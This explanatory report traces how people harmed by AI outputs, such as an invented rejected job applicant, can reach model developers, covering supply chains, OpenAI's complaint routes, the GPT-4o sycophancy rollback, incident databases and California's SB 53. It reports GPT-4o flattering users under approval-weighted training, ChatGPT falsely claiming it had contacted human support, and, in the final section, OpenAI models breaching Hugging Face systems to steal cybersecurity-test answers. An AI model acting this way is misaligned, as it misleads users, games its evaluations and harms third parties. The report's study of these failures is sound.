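# How people affected by AI systems can reach the companies that develop the models

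## Who is affected by an AI model, and who stands between them and its developer?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to do many tasks, such as writing, summarising, translating and answering questions. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides how it behaves by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest developers. People encounter these models in the developers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and in thousands of other companies' products, including hiring software, medical note-taking tools and customer-service lines. An affected person is anyone helped or harmed by the output of such a system, whether or not they use it. Affected people are often not the developer's customers, and they may not know which model was used.

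If a fault lies in the model itself, only the developer can remove it at the source. The developer can learn of the fault through a direct complaint, an incident report, a bug bounty (a reward for people who find and report flaws), a report that a customer is breaking the developer's rules, a lawsuit, a regulator, or a buyer with a contract to renew. Which of these routes a person can use depends on how they encountered the system and how many organisations stand between them and the developer.

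### From the developer to the affected person

Researchers use the term "AI supply chain" for the organisations that jointly produce AI products. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, searched news articles, press releases and company blogs for their business relationships, and arrived at about 9,700 organisations. They describe the result as more of a network than a line because one company can hold several places in it. Amazon, for example, rents out computing power, trains its own models and sells access to other developers' models. The map is incomplete because private deals do not appear in public documents.

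A complaint has to follow one path through that network. The full path goes from the developer to a cloud host, which runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it; then to an application vendor, which builds a product on the model; then to a deployer, the employer, hospital or public agency that uses the product; and finally to the affected person. Some paths are shorter. A ChatGPT user deals with the developer directly, and many vendors buy from the developer without a cloud host. Companies along the way may also alter the model. In an example from *AI Supply Chains* (2025), one organisation trains a language model and a maker of healthcare apps fine-tunes it, training it further for its own purpose. A bad answer could then result from either company's work.

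Each company tends to know its own suppliers and customers, but little about anyone further away. The gap is widest when a cloud company hosts the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot access. According to AWS's documentation, the developer therefore cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's replies. Microsoft gives customers a similar assurance about the models it hosts as "Azure Direct Models", including OpenAI's. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models on Bedrock, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does any reviewing and Anthropic does not receive the text. The same developer's arrangement can differ at another host. An answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's help site, describes the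 Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry service as running on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, with Anthropic processing the prompts.

Business customers want this separation, and it also keeps an affected person's data from one more company. But it means a developer that hears about a harmful output often cannot look it up.

Users normally do not see the system prompt, which is text that a company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation along the chain can add its own, often without knowing what the others wrote. A developer who tests the model without these prompts may then fail to reproduce what the affected person experienced.

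Information also passes poorly from suppliers to the organisations that use their AI systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why these organisations may be unaware of a system's risks: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; suppliers may not realise they have created a risk; and some risks arise only when parts from several suppliers interact, so nobody could have seen them earlier.

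Outsiders cannot fill in much of this from public sources. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scorecard, scored 13 developers on 100 questions, which covered, among other things, the five leading outside products that use their model and their five largest business users. Even a complete answer about products would have named only five out of thousands. The average score across all 100 questions was about 41, and the use and impact of models after release were among the topics on which developers disclosed least.

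### Four positions

Scholars classify the people whom AI harms in several ways. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses categories such as user, participant, member of the public, prominent person and employee. For tracing a complaint, the useful distinction is how the person relates to whoever operates the system, which gives four positions.

**The direct user** types the question and reads the answer. She has accepted a company's terms of service, can save the conversation, and usually has a feedback button. If she uses a vendor's product, the terms and the button may both belong to the vendor.

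**The person judged** is assessed by someone else using an AI system. She may be a job applicant, a tenant, or a patient whose records a model sorts by urgency. She sees the decision but rarely the model output behind it.

**The person targeted** is harmed by something another user makes with a model, such as a fake nude image, a cloned voice or a fraudulent message. She has the harmful output but usually cannot tell which model made it. Her interests and the developer's can coincide, because the developer's usage policy (its rules on what users and customers may do with its models) may well forbid what the other user did.

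A **bystander** is someone affected by an AI system who neither uses it nor is its subject or target. Examples include a pedestrian hit by a driverless car and a man whom a chatbot wrongly describes as a criminal when a stranger asks about his town. The man may never learn what the chatbot said.

One person can have more than one relationship to an AI model. A call-centre worker may use an AI tool to draft replies while the same tool scores her performance.

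### One rejected applicant

Dana, an invented applicant, applies for a job as a logistics planner. The employer uses hiring software that sends each CV to a language model and shows the recruiter a 100-word summary. The summary of Dana's CV leaves out the three years she ran a depot. The recruiter reads only the summary and rejects Dana, who receives a two-line email.

The set-up is realistic. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the experiment in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring, and they note that recruiters may rely on summaries in place of full CVs. They gave six models from 2024 the same CVs with different first names and, in some runs, different extracurricular activities, then compared the summaries for tone, readability and similar features. Up to 20% of the statistical tests (not of the summaries) showed a difference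 between Black and white applicants, compared with 3% for gender. The researchers called the discrepancies in summaries "some but not considerable". The ranking step before summarising was far less stable. On average, changing the name pushed nearly half of the top five CVs out of the top five. Changes unrelated to race or gender, such as typing errors, sometimes had equally large effects.

So even if Dana obtained her own summary, it would prove little. With only her own CV, she couldn't tell whether a missing job was an accident of one run or the result of a bias, which shows only when somebody compares many CVs.

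Dana knows who the employer is and can write to it. Her application does not create an employment contract, but discrimination or data-protection law may give her rights against the employer. The employer has both her CV and the summary, and could correct her case the same afternoon by having someone read the CV. It may also be able to stop using the summaries. Greenhouse, a real vendor of hiring software, lets customers switch AI features on and off. But the recruiter has no reason to suspect an error.

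*The application vendor.* Dana may notice the vendor's name in the web address of the application form. At most she has accepted its privacy notice; the contract for the software is between the vendor and the employer. The vendor wrote the instruction that asks for 100 words, and could change it to ask for a complete job history or switch to another model. If Dana went looking, she might find the vendor's list of "subprocessors", the companies that handle personal data on its behalf. In its own list, Greenhouse names both OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers of language models for "AI product features and internal operational support", but doesn't state which feature uses which. A list like that would leave Dana with two possible developers. Employ, which sells the hiring programs Jobvite and Lever, promises Jobvite's customers advance notice of a new supplier and a chance to object. Those customers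 are employers, so the promise doesn't cover applicants.

*The cloud host*, if there is one, is invisible to Dana and contracts with the vendor. It can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but it does not control how the model summarises. Its automatic checks look for abuse and are unlikely to flag a bland summary that omits a job.

*The developer* is the only company that could train the model to stop dropping such jobs for applicants in every product that uses it. Dana has no contract with the developer and sees no sign of its involvement. If a cloud host runs the model, the developer has probably never received her CV either.

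*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses to a harm in the supply chain: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it, and preventing it. Dana wants correction through a new review of her application, which the employer can give her without the developer knowing about her case. Improving the model would protect later applicants but wouldn't help Dana. A complaint can therefore lead to redress for the person harmed, a change in the model, or both.

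### What a developer can change

A developer that decides to act can do so in four ways. A *model change* alters the trained model by training it further, returning to an earlier version or replacing it. A *system change* alters something around the model, such as a filter, a hidden instruction, an age check or a product setting. An *account action* warns, restricts or bans one user or customer without changing the model. The developer can also rewrite its policy.

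| What changes | How fast | Whom it reaches | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | About a day to restore an old version; weeks or months to train a new one | Everyone whose product runs that version | Easily while the old version exists, but the update's improvements go too |
| The system around it | Hours for an instruction; longer for a new feature such as an age check | Users of the product in question | Easily |
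| One account | At once, after however long the investigation takes | One user, or one company and everybody who depends on its product | Easily, by restoring access |
| The written policy | On publication | Every user on paper; in practice, those against whom the developer enforces it | Easily |

OpenAI used the first two within about a day of each other in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had reached all its intended users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It edited the hidden instruction late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published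 a comparison of the instructions before and after; the old one included the phrase "adapt to the user's tone and preference". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

That speed depended on already having a better version available. Training a new version is slower, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year. It is also riskier, since OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. A developer therefore has some reason to hesitate before retraining a model over one complaint.

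A repair to ChatGPT would not necessarily help Dana. An application vendor may have tied its product to one dated version of a model, and a cloud host runs its own copy, so the vendor and the host get the correction only when they switch to a new version. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer, so owners of faulty copies can keep using them for as long as they like.

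Suspending or banning an account helps people targeted by someone using a model more than people judged by a model. A ban stops a fraudster, at least on that service, but Dana's vendor has broken no rule. When a cloud host runs the model, the host may act instead of the developer. Microsoft can slow down or suspend a customer's access when it detects abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails the account holder with questions and may suspend the account if the holder does not answer. The person who suffered the abuse is not included in that exchange.

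The written policy is the weakest of the four on its own. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, but the release process had no test for it.

### Four conditions for a complaint to have an effect

For a complaint to change what a developer does, the affected person, or someone acting for them, must know that AI was involved, identify the developer, and find someone who has a duty to listen or wants to, and the developer must then act on the complaint.

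The first condition already fails often in hiring. In a Greenhouse survey of 2,950 job seekers in five countries, only 18% said employers had clear AI policies, HR Dive reported. In the same survey, according to Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 70% had never been clearly told upfront that AI would evaluate them, and 21% found out only after an interview had started. Applicants eventually learn that an interviewer is an AI, but a recruiter can read an AI summary of their application without them finding out.

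New York City requires employers to tell candidates when they use an automated tool to screen them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this duty applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer like Dana's could argue that it does none of these with a summary. The notice covers the qualifications that the tool assesses and the right to ask for an alternative process. Dana could receive it and still fail the second condition, because she would not have the developer's name. Her complaint could reach the developer through the employer or the vendor, but each would have to choose to pass it on.

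The third condition can fail even where a public body has the job of taking complaints. DLA Piper reports that when New York State auditors called New York City's 311 hotline with test complaints about AI hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place instead of the responsible department. The law can also impose duties on companies higher up the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act assigns obligations to several of its participants, and that the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective components and software strictly liable, meaning no proof of negligence is needed.

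The fourth condition depends on the developer, which needs more than goodwill to meet it. Its staff need the faulty text, or enough similar cases to reproduce the fault. They have to work out whether the fault comes from the model or from an instruction that a vendor added. They must also judge that a correction is worth the risk of making the model worse for everyone else. If Dana's complaint got that far, it would concern one job missing from one summary. The developer may never have seen that summary, and the model might not produce it again.

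## What happens to a complaint sent straight to the developer?

Suppose Dana learns that an OpenAI model wrote the summary of her CV, and she wants to complain to OpenAI. The company offers rating buttons inside ChatGPT, a public form for reporting content, a support service, privacy request forms (created partly under pressure from regulators) and, in a few countries, forms tied to local law. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also put rating buttons in their chatbots (Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok). But Dana never discussed her application with a chatbot, so she has no answer to rate. She also has no link to the summary to enter in OpenAI's report form.

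### OpenAI's reporting routes

OpenAI describes most of its reporting routes on one help page. The routes differ in who can use them and what the reporter can expect to hear back.

| Route | Who can use it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down under a ChatGPT answer, then "Safety or Legal concern" | A ChatGPT user, from inside the conversation | None mentioned in OpenAI's instructions |
| "Report" button on a shared conversation | Anyone who has the link, without signing in | None mentioned |
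| "Report" button on a GPT (a customised ChatGPT that another user has built) | Anyone who can open that GPT | None mentioned |
| "Report Content" form on OpenAI's website | Members of the public, preferably with a link to the content | Acknowledgement of receipt |
| Australian online-safety form | People using OpenAI's services in Australia | Acknowledgement; OpenAI aims to review within 10 business days |

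OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* describes the option to report without an account, and OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* gives the ten-day target. OpenAI has a separate form for UK users who believe the company is breaking Britain's Online Safety Act.

The web form is the widest of these routes. In *Report Content*, OpenAI asks anyone reporting illegal content to explain in detail why it is illegal and, if possible, to name the law. It warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. OpenAI promises to notify the content's owner if it acts, but it doesn't promise to notify the person who reported it.

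Someone targeted with a fake image usually has the image but no link to the conversation in which a user made it. Some complaints are about a person rather than a single piece of content, as when a stalking victim notified OpenAI about one of its users.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a partly automated review process. As one possible result, the help page says a "Model Quality" team may add filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on an unreliable website. This change to the system would help everyone who asks ChatGPT about the same subject.

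### Who gets an answer

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the web form in September 2025. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account for "Mimi", an invented 13-year-old in Dublin, and held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They sometimes overcame ChatGPT's reluctance by saying the answer was for a presentation. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, OpenAI sent one reply in two weeks. It arrived after seven days, did not identify which report it answered and offered no next step.

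The test was small and measured only replies. All 20 reports came from one account and two conversations, so OpenAI may have dealt with them together. OpenAI may also have corrected something without telling the reporter, and a real 13-year-old would have had no way to find out.

Some people take their complaints about AI companies to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The news site Gizmodo used a freedom-of-information request to obtain 93 complaints about ChatGPT, covering about a year up to mid-2025. Many described ordinary problems, such as a subscription that was hard to cancel, a fake ChatGPT site, or bad advice on feeding a puppy. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* prints eight of the complaints, most chosen because they concern mental health. Six are mainly about psychological harm, including delusions and a fear of assassination, and a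 seventh alleges emotional harm and the theft of ideas. Gizmodo didn't count such allegations among all 93, so the eight cannot show how common they were.

Several complainants described trying to reach OpenAI. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She had not raised it with OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. A subscriber in Pennsylvania thought their complaint had already been submitted, because ChatGPT said it had passed the problem to human support and was contacting the support team every hour. It later said it had contacted nobody. It is natural for people who are used to asking ChatGPT for help to complain to it as well, but those complaints may not reach anyone at OpenAI.

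FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, later obtained about 200 complaints about several AI companies. The two sets may overlap, so their totals should not be added together. In FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, a customer paying Anthropic $100 a month writes that support did not answer repeated messages. Other people reached a developer but did not get the help they wanted. In the complaint files FedScoop published, a ChatGPT subscriber who had accidentally deleted an account asked OpenAI to recover the data. OpenAI refused the same day, and refused again after a longer request with proof of payment.

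Neither outlet could verify the complaints, and people who write to a regulator are probably angrier than most. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint either. It stores them in a database for law enforcement and uses them to choose what to investigate. Its spokesperson would not say whether it was using the complaints to investigate any AI service.

### How a rating enters training

A rating can have an effect even if nobody replies to it, because the developer can use it to train the model. After a model has learned from text, OpenAI improves it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses several scores, called reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Users can't rate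 every answer written during training, so developers commonly train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would react.

In a simplified version with two signals, each answer gets a score for quality and a score for approval, both between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a weight *w* for approval:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

In a hypothetical example, a user has sold four hand-painted phone cases to friends and asks whether to quit her job and sell them full time. The candid answer suggests trying it at weekends first, while the flattering one praises her courage and mentions the risk in its last line. The scores below are invented.

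| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total at *w* = 0.1 | Total at *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.770 | 0.740 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

The candid answer scores 0.10 higher on quality and 0.45 lower on approval. It wins when approval has a weight of 0.1 but loses when the weight is 0.2, even though quality still makes up four-fifths of the total. If *w* is the weight on approval, the order flips when 0.45*w* is greater than 0.10(1 − *w*), which is when *w* exceeds about 0.18.

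The flattering answer can win at such a low weight because it is nearly as good. If its quality were only 0.40, the weight on approval would have to exceed 0.47. A modest weight on approval therefore mostly changes the outcome when the answers are close in quality. This is common with requests for personal advice, which often have no single correct answer. Even a lead of 0.01 can matter, because training can make flattery a habit if it wins narrowly on many thousands of prompts.

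Ratings also come only from people who see the buttons. If anyone rates Dana's summary, it will be the recruiter, who sees a short, readable text and doesn't know that a job is missing. A thumbs-up would count in favour of the summary that harmed Dana.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update describes much the same mechanism. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the sycophancy further. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it because they don't have the training data or the weights.

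Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through sets of test questions, where its behaviour generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so user approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

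Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In the few days between the release and the rollback, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. In its first public account, it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". OpenAI did not separate the effect of complaints from the effect of its own monitoring, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have acted as fast without them.

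OpenAI also promised changes to how it trains and releases models. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said that problems with a model's personality could block a launch even if the A/B test results were good. That last change may be the most valuable result of the episode if OpenAI kept its promise, because a few testers' concerns could then outweigh thousands of approving clicks. Anyone using ChatGPT could see that the old model was back, but the evidence for these promises is OpenAI's own statement.

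### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

Just over three months later, other users protested when OpenAI took the same model away. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People posted petitions and testimonials on X under the hashtag #keep4o. That weekend Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He announced the model's return the following Tuesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

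*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and in about 13% they described depending on it for work. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a campaign about users' rights, although the data can show only that the two occurred together. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users wanted.

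According to OpenAI (2026), the complaints that led it to act came from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are paying subscribers. They wanted more time to adapt their work, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. This fairly small group got a result within days. They were both paying and complaining in public, and it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

OpenAI first responded with a system change, making GPT-4o available to subscribers again while keeping GPT-5 as the default. The company says the same feedback also "directly shaped" the personality of the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led to settings for warmth and enthusiasm. That would mean the feedback led to a model change too, but again only OpenAI can know whether it did.

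The restoration lasted six months, and users who picked GPT-4o during that time did not always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that the improvements were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

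The campaign continued, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision. Wu collected 61,846 original posts up to the end of March 2026. Organisations on business and education plans could use GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Users had now made conflicting demands of OpenAI over one model, and the FTC complaints show the same split. Some people reported that ChatGPT had drawn them or a relative into a delusion or an emotional bond. Another person, in FedScoop's selection, reported that after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, they shook uncontrollably and a psychiatrist changed their medication. OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A warmer model would please the person who lost GPT-4o but might harm others, and counting complaints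 does not settle which matters more.

### Volume, false reports and privacy

The number of complaints is a difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one than it sounds. If one in every 100,000 of those 700 million weekly users sent OpenAI a written complaint each week, it would receive 7,000 a week. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 1,750 hours, or about 44 full-time staff, which OpenAI could afford. Investigating them would take much longer. To protect its support staff, OpenAI may combine related requests, limit disruptive traffic or cut off people who are abusive, but it could mistake a desperate person who writes ten times in a night for a nuisance.

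Some complaints are wrong. The FTC files include one from a person who lost thousands of dollars to a fake job site with "openai" in its web address, and others from people who had confused cryptocurrency services with xAI. Several complainants offer the chatbot's statements as proof of wrongdoing. One wrote to the FTC that three versions of ChatGPT had independently confirmed that OpenAI stole the complainant's ideas. A language model can produce such statements without any information about what the company did, so they are worthless as evidence of theft. But they are fairly good evidence that the model makes unfounded claims about its developer, a fault that staff can easily miss if they dismiss the accusation.

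Privacy limits what staff may look at and what they can say afterwards. To investigate the complaint from the mother in Utah, OpenAI would have to read her son's conversations, and telling her what it found would reveal them. This is a good reason not to tell people who complain what happened to somebody else's account, but it doesn't explain why they should hear nothing at all, because OpenAI could confirm that someone had read the complaint without revealing anything about another user.

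### What developers publish about complaints

Outsiders could judge these routes better if developers published how many complaints they receive and what they do about them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, covers much of this. Its 100 questions include whether a developer discloses a way to send feedback, summarises the main kinds of feedback it receives, runs a bug bounty, discloses incidents of misuse, and publishes how and how often it enforces its usage policy.

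These questions are among 36 about what happens after a model's release. Developers scored about 18 on average, ranging from 7 to 33. They did better here than on questions about how they build their models, but the 36 also cover easier matters, such as which uses the rules forbid. Bug bounties are one of only two topics in the index on which OpenAI disclosed enough for a point and Anthropic did not.

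Total transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, by 14 points for OpenAI and 29 for Meta, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, an image generator company, tied for the lowest score at 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added 55 new questions and made others stricter. But the share of contacted developers that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

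The index gives credit for disclosure, not for treating people well, so a developer could earn the point for feedback by publishing a summary of its complaints without answering any of them. The 2025 edition also replaced earlier questions about whether developers justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals with questions about how often they enforce the rules and how those rules vary by region. The earlier questions were probably more useful to users who had lost an account.

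Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers the same gap. The nonprofit, whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, rated the progress that 13 organisations made between 2025 and 2026. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them, but not xAI. On sharing user feedback, both the leading organisations and the rest made "moderate" progress. On reporting incidents and policy violations, the leaders made moderate progress and the rest "limited" progress. These ratings describe a year's change from a starting point that could be low, so little may be public even where progress was moderate.

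In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the organisation's 2025 report, Tanjaya and Pratt say that sharing user feedback includes explaining how the developer uses it. This is the information a complainant most needs, but there is little of it apart from OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o. Tanjaya and Pratt list missing standards and misaligned incentives among the obstacles. The incentives are misaligned because a developer that publishes its complaints gives journalists and lawyers material that a silent competitor does not.

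Developers report AI-generated or uploaded images of child sexual abuse, and they voluntarily disclose some security incidents. But Partnership on AI found that the extent of other misuse remains unknown, that reporting often overlooks wider harms to users and society, and that developers prioritize feedback on security risks over feedback on broader safety concerns. Given those priorities, a researcher who tricks a chatbot into leaking data has a better chance of being heard than the mother in Utah.

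## Do incident reports reach the developer?

Instead of writing to OpenAI, Dana could report her rejection as an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system played a part in harm, loss or a broken rule. Public databases collect such incidents, mostly from the news. Anyone can use a California form to report the most serious ones to the state. Several laws also require developers to report serious incidents to a government. These systems differ in who may report, which events count and who reads the reports, and few give the developer a reason to answer the person who was harmed.

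### Databases built from news

Anyone can use a web form to submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and editors review each submission. But the database consists of published reports, mainly news stories, so Dana would need a journalist to cover her rejection first. A similar collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also relies on public reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related headlines from around the world, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026).

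The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model. After a plane crash, specialist investigators publish a detailed account that other companies can use to avoid the same failure. The database's intended readers include engineers and product managers at AI companies. But AI has no comparable investigators, and a news story rarely contains enough technical detail for an engineer to find the fault.

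Richards and colleagues examined whether companies respond to the incidents in the database. They downloaded it on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, and sorted the incidents by who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Since 2023 the editors have tagged reports that record a public response from a company responsible for the system. The researchers read all 638 reports on the incidents that had at least one tagged report, then compared incidents that drew a response with similar ones that did not.

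The editors had tagged 163 reports, about 3.4% of the total, and these belonged to 48 incidents, or 5%. Most of the tags were wrong. The mistagged reports described what victims, parents or lawmakers had done, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. Only five reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative, and these cover at most about one incident in 200. (One sentence in the paper gives the number of tagged reports as 64, but the discussion uses 163, and only 163 fits the finding that 97% of them failed the definition.)

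One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from a company whose security robot had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In a third, Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis. The companies said they intended to improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what the companies had learnt or would do differently.

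These figures probably understate how often developers react. A company can read about a fault and fix it without saying so publicly, and the editors may miss a public statement. The collection is also skewed towards surprising stories in English, and a few contributors submitted many of them.

Richards and colleagues' comparison of similar incidents is more informative for Dana. They found no response from a large technology company when another business had deployed its language model, as in Dana's case, but they did find responses when the company ran the chatbot itself. They also saw tentative signs that organisations get more of a response than individuals do. For example, Microsoft published a blog post after Tay insulted users, but opened an inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed another organisation.

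Publicity can have a large effect without reaching a developer. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The database has 21 tagged responses to the case, more than for almost any other, covering actions by parents, the school, the police and politicians. One student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The database lists no developer or deployer for the incident, so the pressure went to lawmakers instead.

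### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers themselves to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty covers companies that have trained a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

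The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four types of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" results in actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

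A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

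Most of the harms in the incident databases fall far short of this.

| Harm | Critical safety incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI summary leaves a job out of Dana's CV | No | It involves no injury, stolen weights or loss of control |
| A student makes a fake nude image of a classmate | No | A person directed the model, and the harm is not physical injury |
| Scammers use AI-generated pictures of Brad Pitt to take $850,000 from a woman | No | People ran the scam, and the loss is under a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold |
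| A chatbot encourages a user to take his own life | Probably not | One death can be enough after a "loss of control", but the law doesn't define that term, and the chatbot may have been working as released |

Legislators wrote SB 53 to warn the state about disasters, and a high threshold could keep its emergency office from overlooking such a warning among thousands of complaints about CVs. But a person with an ordinary complaint about AI could easily mistake the state's form for the right place to send it.

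### The form for the public

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can now file reports confidentially. The law requires the reporting form to cover the date, a short description, whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, and why the incident qualifies. An affected person probably can't answer the last two questions, because the answers depend on what happened inside the company.

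Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, according to the reporting section as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack. The section doesn't require the office to reply to a person who files a report or to forward the report to the developer. It allows the office to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

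Members of the public also cannot find out whether the developer has filed its own report, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. Cal OES does not say on its portal how many reports it has received. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined data, but the summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it would omit any report from the public that nobody opened.

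Another clause in SB 53 may be more useful to Dana. It requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a way for people to communicate with the developer. The clause has no 50-death threshold, but it doesn't require the developer to answer. The law gives employees stronger protection by shielding whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025).

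### A serious breach below the threshold

The law's first large test came in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that they were, in effect, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible.

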